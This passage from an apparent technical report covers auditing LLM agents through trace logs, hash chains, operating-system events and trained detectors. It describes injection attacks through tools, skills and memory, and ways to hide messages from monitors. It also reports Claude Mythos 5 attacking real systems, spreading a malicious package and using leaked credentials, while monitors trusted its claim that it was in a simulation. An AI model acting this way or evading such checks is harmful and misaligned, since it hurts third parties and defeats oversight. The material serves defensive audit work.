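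These systems cannot distinguish an attack from ordinary work if it uses only normal steps and values. Forrest and colleagues already expected to miss intruders who used somebody else's account, because the programs would make the usual system calls. In Dang's example for agents, a profile that allows an agent to read several tickets in a row may also allow it to read far more than its task requires. Dang suggests limiting the number of repeated calls, since Praetor's profile covers the order of calls but not how many times an agent may repeat a loop.

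Knowing the source of an argument helps with only some of these cases. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that Agent-Sentry can't reliably detect a fraudulent invoice that looks like a real one. The user did ask the agent to pay an invoice, and the account number is where it should be. Agent-Sentry also relies partly on the agent's report of where a value came from. It checks some of these reports against the text of earlier results, but an agent under an attacker's influence may still misreport a source.

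Honest mistakes can also stay within the normal pattern. If a customer is owed $15 and the model writes a refund of $45, the call is still inside the limits of $9.50 to $52.50. To catch this, the customer-service profile would have to include what this customer was owed, which past traces cannot supply.

The agent's calls also look normal when the harm happens inside a tool, as with the weather tool that steals passwords. A profile of the tool's own system calls, like the one for sendmail, could detect this harm.

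## Recording what the agent and its tools did

A $45 refund to a customer who is owed $15 can pass every check that runs before the tool call. An auditor can find the mistake later only if the trace contains the information needed to detect it.

### What a useful trace contains

A good record of that refund might look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-01T10:42:07Z",
  "session": "s-1837",
  "step": 2,
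  "agent": "support-agent, version 3.2",
  "user_request": "Refund the $15 delivery charge on order 88213",
  "tool": "issue_refund, version 1.4",
  "arguments": { "order": "88213", "amount": 45 },
  "result": "Refund of $45 issued",
  "decision": "allow",
  "rule": "refund amount from 9.50 to 52.50",
  "approved_by": null
}
```

Each part helps an auditor answer a different question:

| Part of the record | Question it helps answer |
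|---|---|
| Session, step and time | Which calls belong together, and in what order did they run? |
| Agent and version | Did the problem begin with an update to the agent? |
| User's request | Does the call fit what the user wanted? |
| Tool and version | Had the tool changed since someone approved it? |
| Arguments and result | What did the agent ask for, and what did the tool return? |
| Decision and rule | Why did the gateway allow the call? |
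| Approval | Did a person approve the call, and who was it? |

Here the amount is $15 in the request but $45 in the call, so the mistake is easy to see. Without the request, the record would look like any other refund.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and compares logging methods on ten criteria. One is whether the log includes the permissions that determined if an action was allowed, since the agent's identity alone doesn't show this. Another is where the recording takes place. Code inside the agent's software can record details such as its plans, while a gateway can record calls without changing the agent but misses whatever stays inside the agent. The survey also warns that a detailed log may not be sufficient evidence. For example, a log could contain every message the model wrote and still not show who approved a payment.

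### A common format and a legal duty

Logs from different agents are easier to search if they use the same field names. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, is developing a shared set of names. It represents each operation as a span, a record with a start time, an end time and a link to the operation that led to it. The span for a refund could link to the span for the agent's whole task.

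OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* conventions include fields for a tool call's ID (`gen_ai.tool.call.id`) and arguments (`gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`), and for the agent's name, ID and version. According to the AI infrastructure company TrueFoundry, the conventions also cover the client's and server's sides of an MCP call and a way to link the two. OpenTelemetry has moved the conventions to a separate repository, where their status is still "Development", so the field names may change.

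The conventions are more useful for debugging software than for auditing it. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* points out that the fields identify which agent ran, but not who authorised it, under what limits, or whether those limits held. An operator who wants the last three fields of the refund record has to add them.

The European Union will legally require some agents to keep logs. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires automatic logging in high-risk systems, according to a summary by the consultancy Tech Jack Solutions. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including this one. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

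The stand-alone group includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An agent that ranks job applicants would probably fall under the duty, while one that only edits code probably wouldn't.

### How a hash chain reveals changes

Someone who wants to hide a mistake or an attack may edit the log. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. It uses the same kind of hash as the pinning of tool definitions, but each hash covers both the new record and the hash before it:

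*h*ₙ = *H*(record *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁)

*H* is a hash function such as SHA-256. Here is a chain of three records, with short invented hashes in place of the real ones, which have 64 characters:

| Record | Content | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_ticket`, order 88213 | 0000 | a41f |
| 2 | `issue_refund`, $45 | a41f | 7c02 |
| 3 | `send_email`, to the customer | 7c02 | e9b8 |

Suppose someone changes $45 to $15 in record 2. An auditor who recomputes that record's hash gets, say, 1d6a instead of the stored 7c02. If the person who made the change also replaces the stored hash with 1d6a, record 3 still contains 7c02 as its previous hash, so it no longer matches record 2.

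The editor could go further and recompute record 3 too, so that the chain ends in 5f93 instead of e9b8. The chain is then consistent again, and an auditor who has only the altered file can't detect the change. There are two common protections against this:

- **Signing each record.** The logging program signs every record with a private key. An editor without the key can recompute the hashes but can't produce valid signatures for the altered records. This doesn't help if the editor controls the machine that holds the key.
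- **Publishing the latest hash.** The operator regularly sends the latest hash to a place where nobody can rewrite it. If the operator has published e9b8, a chain that ends in 5f93 can't be the original, even if all its signatures are valid. The published hash doesn't reveal what the records contain.

Publishing a hash also makes deletions from the end of the log detectable. If someone deletes record 3, the remaining chain still has correct hashes and signatures, but it no longer contains the published hash e9b8.

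Yuan and colleagues' AEGIS gateway logs every decision, along with details of any human review. It combines a hash chain with signatures, and each agent has its own signing key.

Praetor adds only blocked calls to its chain. Each entry contains the session, the agent's current state in the profile, the tool, the arguments and the time. Praetor writes the entry to disk before reporting the failure to the agent, so a crash in between can't lose it. Dang's design also publishes the latest hash at regular intervals, but the open-source version doesn't. An attacker who takes over the machine could still delete anything added since the last publication.

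A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged. Praetor adds no entry to its chain for an attack it wrongly allows, and AEGIS doesn't record calls that bypass its software, so neither log would show the weather tool reading a password file.

An entry can also be false from the start. If a tool pays out $45 and returns "Refund of $15 issued", the gateway hashes and signs the false result like any other. The chain then proves only that nobody has changed the entry since it was recorded.

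### What operating-system events add

An operator can record some of what happens inside a tool by logging its operating-system events. Agent Cross-Layer Evidence (ACE), a collection of 4,047 sessions recorded by King and colleagues, shows how much this helps.

Each session ran Claude Code in a fresh container, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model. Alongside the application records, a Linux program called strace recorded 15 kinds of system call, including those that open files, start programs and connect to other computers.

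The attacks arrived through altered MCP servers, files, web pages, the user's own prompt, the agent's memory files, and retrieved documents or multi-step chains. To create the altered servers, the team wrote harmful changes to 31 real ones. All the stolen credentials were fake.

An attack took effect in 1,358 sessions. The team counted another 2,293 as harmless. Of these, 1,225 contained no attack, and in the other 1,068 either the agent never used the harmful material or the attack was of a kind that leaves no sign in either record. The team left out the remaining 396 sessions because the agent had used the harmful material but the expected effect did not appear.

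The ten detectors fall into four groups:

- **AdaBoost and XGBoost** combine the results of many decision trees.
- **TabPFN and TabICL** are pretrained models for tables of numbers.
- **Three Qwen3 models** read the records as text and judge them, after seeing 14 labelled examples.
- **Two small Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B** also read text, but the team fine-tuned them on ACE sessions.

The first two groups received 29 numbers from the application records, such as the number of failed tool calls, and 57 from the system events, such as the number of outside addresses contacted.

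The next table gives AUROC for six of the 12 kinds of attack, averaged over the ten detectors. Every kind of attack also appeared in the training data or the labelled examples.

| Attack | Successful attacks | Application records | Operating-system events | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent leak through a log | 244 | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Poisoning of an audit log | 11 | 0.608 | 0.932 | 0.954 |
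| Tampering with a tool's schema | 85 | 0.672 | 0.844 | 0.867 |
| Direct reading of credentials | 227 | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |
| Injection through retrieved text | 53 | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Manipulation of the agent's preferences | 29 | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

A silent leak leaves no sign in the transcript, while injection through retrieved text causes few unusual system calls.

Adding system events to application records improved detection of all 12 kinds of attack. The combination also did better than system events alone for every kind except the silent leak, where the difference of 0.006 is too small to matter. Neither record alone was very informative about manipulation of the agent's preferences, but the two together detected it fairly well.

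Simple counts of system events would not have separated most attacks from ordinary work. The median harmless session and the median attack both started seven programs and contacted 11 outside addresses. The groups differed mainly in their extremes. At the 99th percentile, a harmless session started 63 programs and an attack started 23,453.

### Attacks that the detectors had not seen

An operator also needs to detect new kinds of attack. King and colleagues therefore sorted the attacks into seven families and tested each family on detectors that had received no examples of it. The average AUROC over the seven families was:

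| Detector | Application records | Operating-system events | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 0.689 | 0.733 | 0.840 |
| XGBoost | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
| TabPFN | 0.633 | 0.777 | 0.874 |
| TabICL | 0.636 | 0.764 | 0.801 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.705 | 0.775 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.678 | 0.725 | 0.810 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.672 | 0.741 | 0.723 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 0.713 | 0.901 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.722 | 0.882 | 0.920 |
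| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.688 | 0.922 | 0.791 |
| **Average** | **0.684** | **0.797** | **0.832** |

Detection was harder when the attacks were unfamiliar. Using both system events and application records, XGBoost scored 0.850, compared with 0.988 when it had seen every kind of attack. System events were more informative than application records for all ten detectors, and seven did best with both. Llama did much worse with both than with system events alone, which King and colleagues attribute to overfitting on the application text.

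Llama's 0.922 is the highest score in the table, but it may not carry over to real attacks. The system events Llama received included internet addresses and the names of temporary files. The planted attacks sent data to addresses reserved for documentation and testing, which a real attacker wouldn't use. When the team hid most of the addresses and file names in both training and testing, Llama's score fell to 0.759. Hiding them also removed legitimate clues, so the drop doesn't show exactly how much the model relied on features specific to the test.

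AdaBoost and XGBoost received only counts, not the addresses or names themselves, so their scores of 0.840 and 0.850 are better evidence that combining the records helps against unfamiliar attacks.

The team also recorded 592 sessions with a different model, Devstral 2, running in a small agent program they had written. They trained or prompted one detector from each group with ACE sessions from the same attack family, then tested each one on the new agent's sessions. Qwen3-80B scored 0.998, Llama 0.849 and XGBoost 0.842, but TabPFN scored only 0.662.

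TabPFN's poor result came mostly from one number, the count of temporary files. Claude Code creates such files in every session, while the new agent created none in 57% of its sessions. An operator who changes the agent program may therefore need to retrain a detector even if the attacks stay the same.

### Two existing security tools on the same sessions

King and colleagues also tried Falco, a widely used open-source program that applies fixed rules to system events. They used every default rule that strace data could support. At least one rule matched in every session, so Falco flagged every attack and every harmless session. Ranking sessions by the number of matching rules gave an AUROC of 0.565 in the first test and 0.572 on the seven separate families, both close to chance.

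Falco's default rules are meant for servers, where starting a shell, reading an account file or creating a hidden temporary file may be a sign of a break-in. Claude Code does all of these during ordinary work. The trained detectors did much better with the same events, so the poor result is evidence against using the default rules for agents, not against using system events.

An appendix compares four of the trained or prompted detectors with Cisco's MCP Scanner on sessions that involved MCP servers. The scanner used only pattern rules and received only the tool definitions. The test included 731 successful attacks and 1,140 other sessions, and the detectors had seen the same kinds of attack before:

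| Detector | Records used | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | Tool definitions | 15.9% | 16.3% |
| XGBoost | Both | 92.2% | 3.8% |
| TabPFN | Both | 91.7% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-80B | Both | 73.2% | 7.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | Operating-system events | 98.1% | 2.6% |

The scanner could not have found many of these attacks, because 52 of the 82 different malicious changes to servers altered the code and left the tool definitions unchanged. It also missed hostile descriptions that were worded differently from its rules. Adding it to Llama would have caught only one more attack, and adding it to XGBoost would have caught eight more.

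The scanner's false-positive rate probably overstates its errors. The 1,140 other sessions include some in which a tool definition was malicious but the agent never used the tool. If the scanner flagged that definition, the test counted a false alarm, although blocking the tool would have been right. The scanner also works before anything has run, whereas the other detectors judged completed sessions, when it was too late to prevent a leak.

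King and colleagues list three kinds of attack that leave no sign in either record: changing only the content a tool returns, hiding messages in the timing of calls, and hiding messages in blank spaces. They also saved the tool definitions only once, at the start of each session, so the records wouldn't show a server changing its definitions partway through.

### Volume, private data and matching events to sessions

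System events take up far more space than tool calls. The sessions in ACE averaged 15 seconds and about 3,500 events. At that rate, an hour of continuous work would produce about 850,000 events. The average includes some attacks with hundreds of thousands of events, so ordinary work would probably produce fewer.

An operator can shorten the log by keeping only a summary. The language models in the study received at most about 1,500 tokens of system events per session, mainly counts, internet addresses and the names of temporary files. That was enough for them to detect many attacks. But the summary gives only the number of other files opened, so an investigator couldn't tell from it which password file a tool had read.

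Full records, though meant to protect secrets, can expose them to anyone who can read the logs. The team set strace to keep up to 256 bytes of each string that passed through a system call. When a tool read a credentials file, the log therefore included the start of that file, and the transcript could contain the rest. AEGIS likewise stores the arguments of blocked calls, which may include customers' personal details.

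OpenTelemetry's conventions omit the contents of prompts and responses unless the operator chooses to record them, as the monitoring company OpenObserve explains. This protects private data but weakens the audit. If a log omits the request and the arguments, an auditor can see that the agent issued a refund but not that the amount was wrong. Hash chains also complicate the deletion of private data, because removing a customer's details from an old record changes its hash, just as tampering would.

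System events also have to be matched with the session that caused them. An operating system records which process opened a file, but not which user's request led to it. King and colleagues solved this by giving each session its own container and its own copy of strace, which followed every program the agent started. In ten tests, they ran three sessions at once, each with a different marker. None of the 8,240 recorded events carried another session's marker.

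This method doesn't cover agents that share a machine without separate containers, agents that were already running when monitoring began, or agents built into code editors and other desktop programs. It also can't record what happens on a remote MCP server.

Even within one session, the method doesn't identify which tool call caused an event. If the weather tool and a file tool run at the same time and one of them reads a password file, the log shows that the session read the file but may not show which tool read it. King and colleagues describe matching events to individual calls as a harder, open problem.

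## Finding violations in recorded traces

A trace shows what an agent did, but an auditor also needs a rule for deciding whether the agent should have done it. Take the $45 refund to a customer who asked for $15, and suppose the operator also requires a person to approve any refund above $40. The auditor could apply three kinds of rule:

| Kind of finding | Rule | Result for the $45 refund |
|---|---|---|
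| Breach of a stated rule | A person must approve refunds above $40 | Violation: the record shows no approval |
| Departure from the user's request | The refund must match what the user asked for | Violation: the user asked for $15 |
| Statistical anomaly | Refunds normally fall between $9.50 and $52.50 | Nothing unusual |

Wang and colleagues also find in their survey of agent logs that a trace can satisfy one set of criteria and violate another. An anomaly is the weakest of these findings, and a breach of a stated rule is the easiest to defend because anyone can compare the trace with the rule.

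*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that approvals and timestamps missing from the trace limit that comparison. If the refund record had no field for approvals, the auditor couldn't tell whether anyone had approved the refund.

### From a suspicious call to its source and effects

A list of calls doesn't show why the agent made them. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent-BOM, a system that turns the records into a graph. Some nodes represent lasting parts of the agent, such as its tools, skills, prompts and long-term memory. Others represent events in a session, such as a user's message, a document the agent read, a decision, a call or a result. The connections show, for example, which document influenced a decision. Nodes and connections also include security details, such as whether a source is trusted and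 whether the user confirmed an action.

An audit rule *R* has four parts:

*R* = ⟨entry, backward path, forward path, conditions⟩

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a document. The document contains a line telling the reader to run a small program that creates an empty file, and the agent runs it. An auditor would apply the rule for unexpected code execution like this:

1. **Start at the suspicious call.** This is the call to the tool that runs programs.
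2. **Trace backwards.** The call came from a decision, the decision drew on text in the agent's context, and that text came from the document. The user had asked only for a summary.
3. **Trace forwards.** The tool's result shows a new file in the folder.
4. **Apply the conditions.** The call must contain code that goes beyond the expected input, the code must come from an untrusted source and not from the user's explicit instructions, and running it must have affected the system. All three conditions hold, so the auditor reports a violation.

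If the user had asked the agent to run the program, the call and the new file would be the same, but the second condition would not be met. The rule doesn't cover unsuccessful attempts, because the third condition is not met if the program fails to start.

Li and colleagues wrote ten such rules, one for each entry on the nonprofit OWASP's list of agent security risks. They tested the rules on OpenClaw with four staged attacks that together covered all ten risks. In one, a skill presented as a weather tool read private files and sent them to an outside address. The audit connected the installed skill, the call that ran it and the resulting leak. In another, the agent stored a harmful instruction in its long-term memory and acted on it in a later session. An auditor who looked at only the later session would have seen the damage but not where the instruction came from.

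These cases show that an auditor with good records can use the graph to reconstruct an attack, but the team reports no error rates, so it's unclear how often the rules would miss attacks or flag harmless sessions. The method also needs unusually detailed records. The team had to add code to OpenClaw to record how it assembled the model's input, and without such records the backward path can break before it reaches the source. Someone also has to decide which sources count as untrusted and which effects go beyond the task.

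### Rules from the agent's own instructions

Many operators have already written rules for their agents in the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's message. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, which uses a language model to turn these instructions into a list of checkable rules.

AgentPex extracts only explicit rules from the system prompt and the tool schemas. Some concern the agent's replies, such as a ban on subjective comments. Others concern the order of actions, forbidden sequences of calls, or the arguments a tool accepts. For an airline agent, AgentPex extracted 68 rules about replies and 36 about the order of actions. It also predicts which calls the user's task should require and what result they should produce.

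A language model then compares the trace with each group of rules and gives a score from 0 to 100. The overall score is a weighted average, but it can't exceed the lowest score on any check that AgentPex treats as critical, so an agent can't make up for a failure on one of those checks by doing well elsewhere.

In one trace, a customer with seven flight reservations asked the agent to cancel two duplicates. The agent cancelled the right ones and received a perfect score from τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents that mainly checks the final state of the database. AgentPex gave it 85. The agent had made subjective comments and had written to the customer in the same message as a tool call, both of which its instructions forbade. It also never checked that the cancellations had gone through. This last finding is weaker because the check was part of AgentPex's predicted plan, a model's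 guess about how to do the task.

Sharma and colleagues ran AgentPex on 424 traces from agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Of the 58 Claude traces with perfect τ²-bench scores, 48 (83%) contained at least one procedural violation. Many of the violations were minor. For example, writing to the customer while calling a tool accounted for 449 of the 723 violations and occurred in 128 of Claude's 140 traces. The seven cases in which o4-mini skipped a required identity check were much more serious.

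Breaking a procedural rule is only loosely related to failing the task. On τ²-bench, the score for reply rules predicted which traces had failed with an AUROC of 0.680. Flagging every trace that scored below 65 caught 48% of the failures. Some failures are visible only in the database, which AgentPex doesn't have access to.

The team also checked small samples by hand:

| What they checked | Result |
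|---|---|
| 13 reported violations | All 13 were real |
| 10 extracted rules | 9 were accurate and 1 lacked a condition |
| 10 passages from system prompts | AgentPex had captured 9 |

All 13 reports were correct, which is encouraging, but the false-alarm share could still be as high as 25% (exact 95% confidence interval). The team checked only two traces that AgentPex had passed, so the number of missed violations is unknown. AgentPex can also penalise one mistake twice if it puts the same instruction into two groups of rules.

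Checking a trace took 139 seconds and cost about two cents. At that price, an operator could afford to check every trace, but Sharma and colleagues warn that reporting every minor violation could cause alert fatigue.

### Checking old traces against a new rule

An operator may write a rule only after something has gone wrong. For example, it may want to know whether any agent has emailed an address that the user didn't mention. Having a language model reread every stored trace for each new rule takes a lot of compute.

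Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, tested a cheaper method. A language model reads each trace once and writes a ledger, a short factual account of the agent's actions, without knowing which rules will come later. Another model then checks each new rule against the ledger alone. Let *W* be the cost of writing the ledger, *L* the cost of checking it against one rule, and *T* the cost of checking the full trace. The ledger is cheaper once the number of rules *k* satisfies

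*k* > *W* / (*T* − *L*)

On long traces from SHADE-Arena, a test in which some agents secretly carry out a harmful side task, writing the ledger took about 31,900 tokens. Checking one rule then took about 2,100 tokens with the ledger, compared with 30,100 with the full trace, a saving of 28,000. The threshold is therefore 31,900 / 28,000, or about 1.1 rules, so the ledger reduces total token use when there are two or more rules to check. With eight rules, it used about a fifth as many tokens as checking each rule against the full trace.

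Across 900 traces and eight sets of rules, a model with 12 billion parameters checked the shorter ledgers at least as accurately as the full traces, and significantly more accurately on four of the sets. For SHADE-Arena rules that combined several facts, its AUROC was 0.777 with ledgers and 0.706 with full traces. A model with 31 billion parameters scored 0.713 on the full traces. Most of the smaller model's improvement came from one rule, which forbade emails to anyone the user hadn't mentioned.

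The larger model did better with full traces than with ledgers when a rule required counting orders or adding up payments. Ledgers also lost evidence from long tool results and message contents, and sometimes didn't record who took an action. They work better as an index to the traces than as a replacement for them.

### When attacks are rare

To find hijacked agents without writing a rule for every form of attack, an operator can also train a detector on labelled examples. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of such detectors and related methods, including those of Praetor, Agent-Sentry and TraceAegis. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. None of the evaluations varied that share, and six did not test on data from a second source. Only Praetor's evaluation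 included attackers who adapted to the defence.

Real attacks are probably much rarer, which lowers precision. If *π* is the share of sessions with an attack, *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *πR* / (*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

Suppose an operator audits 1,000 sessions, 2% of them contain attacks, and the detector has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20%:

| | Sessions | Flagged |
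|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 20 | 16 |
| Harmless | 980 | 196 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **212** |

Only 16 of the 212 alerts are correct, a precision of about 7.5%.

Abbasi and colleagues found almost exactly this with a real detector. They used Pinjari's collection from *AgentDrift* (2026), which contains 12,536 artificial traces from five areas of work, such as banking and email. It includes 1,500 "hard negatives", which are harmless but difficult to distinguish from attacks. Pinjari screened the data with a language model, which misjudged some of the hard negatives.

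The first four detectors below were trained on AgentDrift. The fifth, Meta's AlignmentCheck, needs no training on traces. It prompts a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions, whether the latest action serves a goal that the user didn't set. Like Claude Code's auto mode, it doesn't show the model tool results. Abbasi and colleagues ran it with two models and used AlignmentCheck's own rule for raising an alert.

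| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision if 2% are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General behaviour, such as number of steps | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| General behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| General behaviour and order of tools | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Words in the trace | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
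| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

The detector in the second row has a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but its precision is 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. If half the test sessions were attacks, its precision would be 80%.

Precision also depends on which harmless sessions the detector has to judge. The same detector's precision rises to 11.7% if all the harmless sessions are ordinary and falls to 3.9% if they are all hard negatives. An evaluation can therefore make a detector look better by using easy harmless cases.

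The word-based detector's perfect precision is misleading because the detector had learned how Pinjari's traces were generated. For instance, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless training traces but in fewer than 5% of the attacked ones, a difference that has nothing to do with how a hijacked agent behaves.

### Tools the detector hasn't seen

Operators often add tools, so a detector will meet some that were missing from its training data. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding the names of tools during testing:

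| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General behaviour | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| General behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| General behaviour and order of tools | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

The detectors' ranking reversed completely, with the one that relied most on familiar tools falling from best to worst. The simplest detector was unaffected because it never used tool names. Once about half the calls used unknown tools, tool counts no longer gave any advantage.

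The main cause was that the training data contained no unknown tools, so the detectors never learned how to treat them. Hiding some tool names at random during training largely solved the problem for the detector that used the order of tools. When every tool was unknown, its AUROC rose from 0.674 to 0.794, and its false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%. It did no worse on familiar tools.

### From one benchmark to another

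The hardest test used traces from AgentDojo, which came from real models and had different tools, tasks and attacks. Abbasi and colleagues compared detectors trained on AgentDrift with the same kinds of detector trained on other AgentDojo tasks. All the scores are AUROC on AgentDojo:

| Detector | Trained on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| General behaviour | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| General behaviour and tool counts | 0.473 | 0.797 |
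| General behaviour and order of tools | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Meaning of each step | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Words in the trace | 0.520 | 0.996 |

Every detector trained on AgentDrift did about as well as guessing on AgentDojo. The right-hand column shows that AgentDojo's attacks could be detected, so the detectors had learned patterns that didn't carry over. Similarly, the skill classifier in MaliciousSkillBench did worse on unseen sources.

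The fourth detector is a reconstruction of a published design. *DriftNet* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.983 for the original on AgentDrift. The reconstruction had an AUROC of 0.998 on AgentDrift but 0.481 on AgentDojo. An operator who saw only the AgentDrift results would have had no reason to expect the drop. The original might transfer better, but Abbasi and colleagues couldn't test it because its code was unavailable.

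AlignmentCheck did transfer, with an AUROC of 0.930 using Llama and 0.934 using Claude Sonnet 5.5. A plausible reason is that it checks whether an action departs from the user's request, which matters in any collection of attacks. But Meta had also evaluated the AlignmentCheck prompt on AgentDojo, so these scores may be somewhat high.

The Llama version flagged 17.3% of harmless AgentDojo sessions. If 2% of sessions were attacks, only 9.6% of its alerts would be correct. The Claude version flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions, so at the same attack rate 32% of its alerts would be correct, or about two false alerts for every true one. That might be manageable, but the 32% estimate is uncertain (20% to 59%), and the figure for the same version on AgentDrift was only 5.4%.

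The study compares only two collections, in one direction, and they differ in too many ways to identify which difference caused the failure. Abbasi and colleagues advise security teams to check a detector's threshold on their own agents' traces before trusting its alerts.

### Searching millions of real traces

Serious violations can be far rarer than one session in 50. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of traces from its own coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were testing the system, and no real conversation reached the highest severity level.

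In 2026, Anthropic searched its records for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during security tests. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident in that set, from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Those incidents involved seven test runs. A detector that wrongly flagged one transcript in a million would have produced about 480 false alarms alongside those seven. The result is reassuring, but either stage could have missed incidents.

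The company also tested whether newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Monitors that read the model's written reasoning after the session would have missed the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitors accepted this.

### What an audit can and can't change

An auditor can use a trace to work out what happened and who was responsible. In the Anthropic incidents, a configuration error left the test machines connected to the internet. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access and didn't specify which systems it was allowed to attack. Claude also disregarded or misread evidence that the systems were real. Responsibility therefore lay partly with the people who set up the tests and partly with the model's behaviour.

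Explaining why a model acted is harder. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, because Claude's reasoning described the targets as simulated. The company later reran Claude Mythos 5 from points in the transcript, giving it clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model usually continued its attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased, and that the company shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote.

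Rerunning a session with one thing changed gives stronger evidence about causes than reading the trace. Wang and colleagues note that rerunning isn't always practical, because some actions can't be undone and some sessions depend on outside services or cost too much to repeat.

Audits can also lead to new rules and tests. *PROBE* (2026), which describes how to train models to find policy violations, suggests using the traces they find to test later versions of an agent. After its investigation, Anthropic added a security exercise with a deliberate configuration error to its pre-release model tests. In the refund example, the operator could require the gateway to compare each refund with the amount owed and block another $45 mistake.

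Finding a violation in recorded traces doesn't reverse the harm. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, and 15 systems had installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Anthropic could notify everyone affected, but it couldn't undo the access. According to Anthropic's July report, real-time monitoring of the test logs would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.
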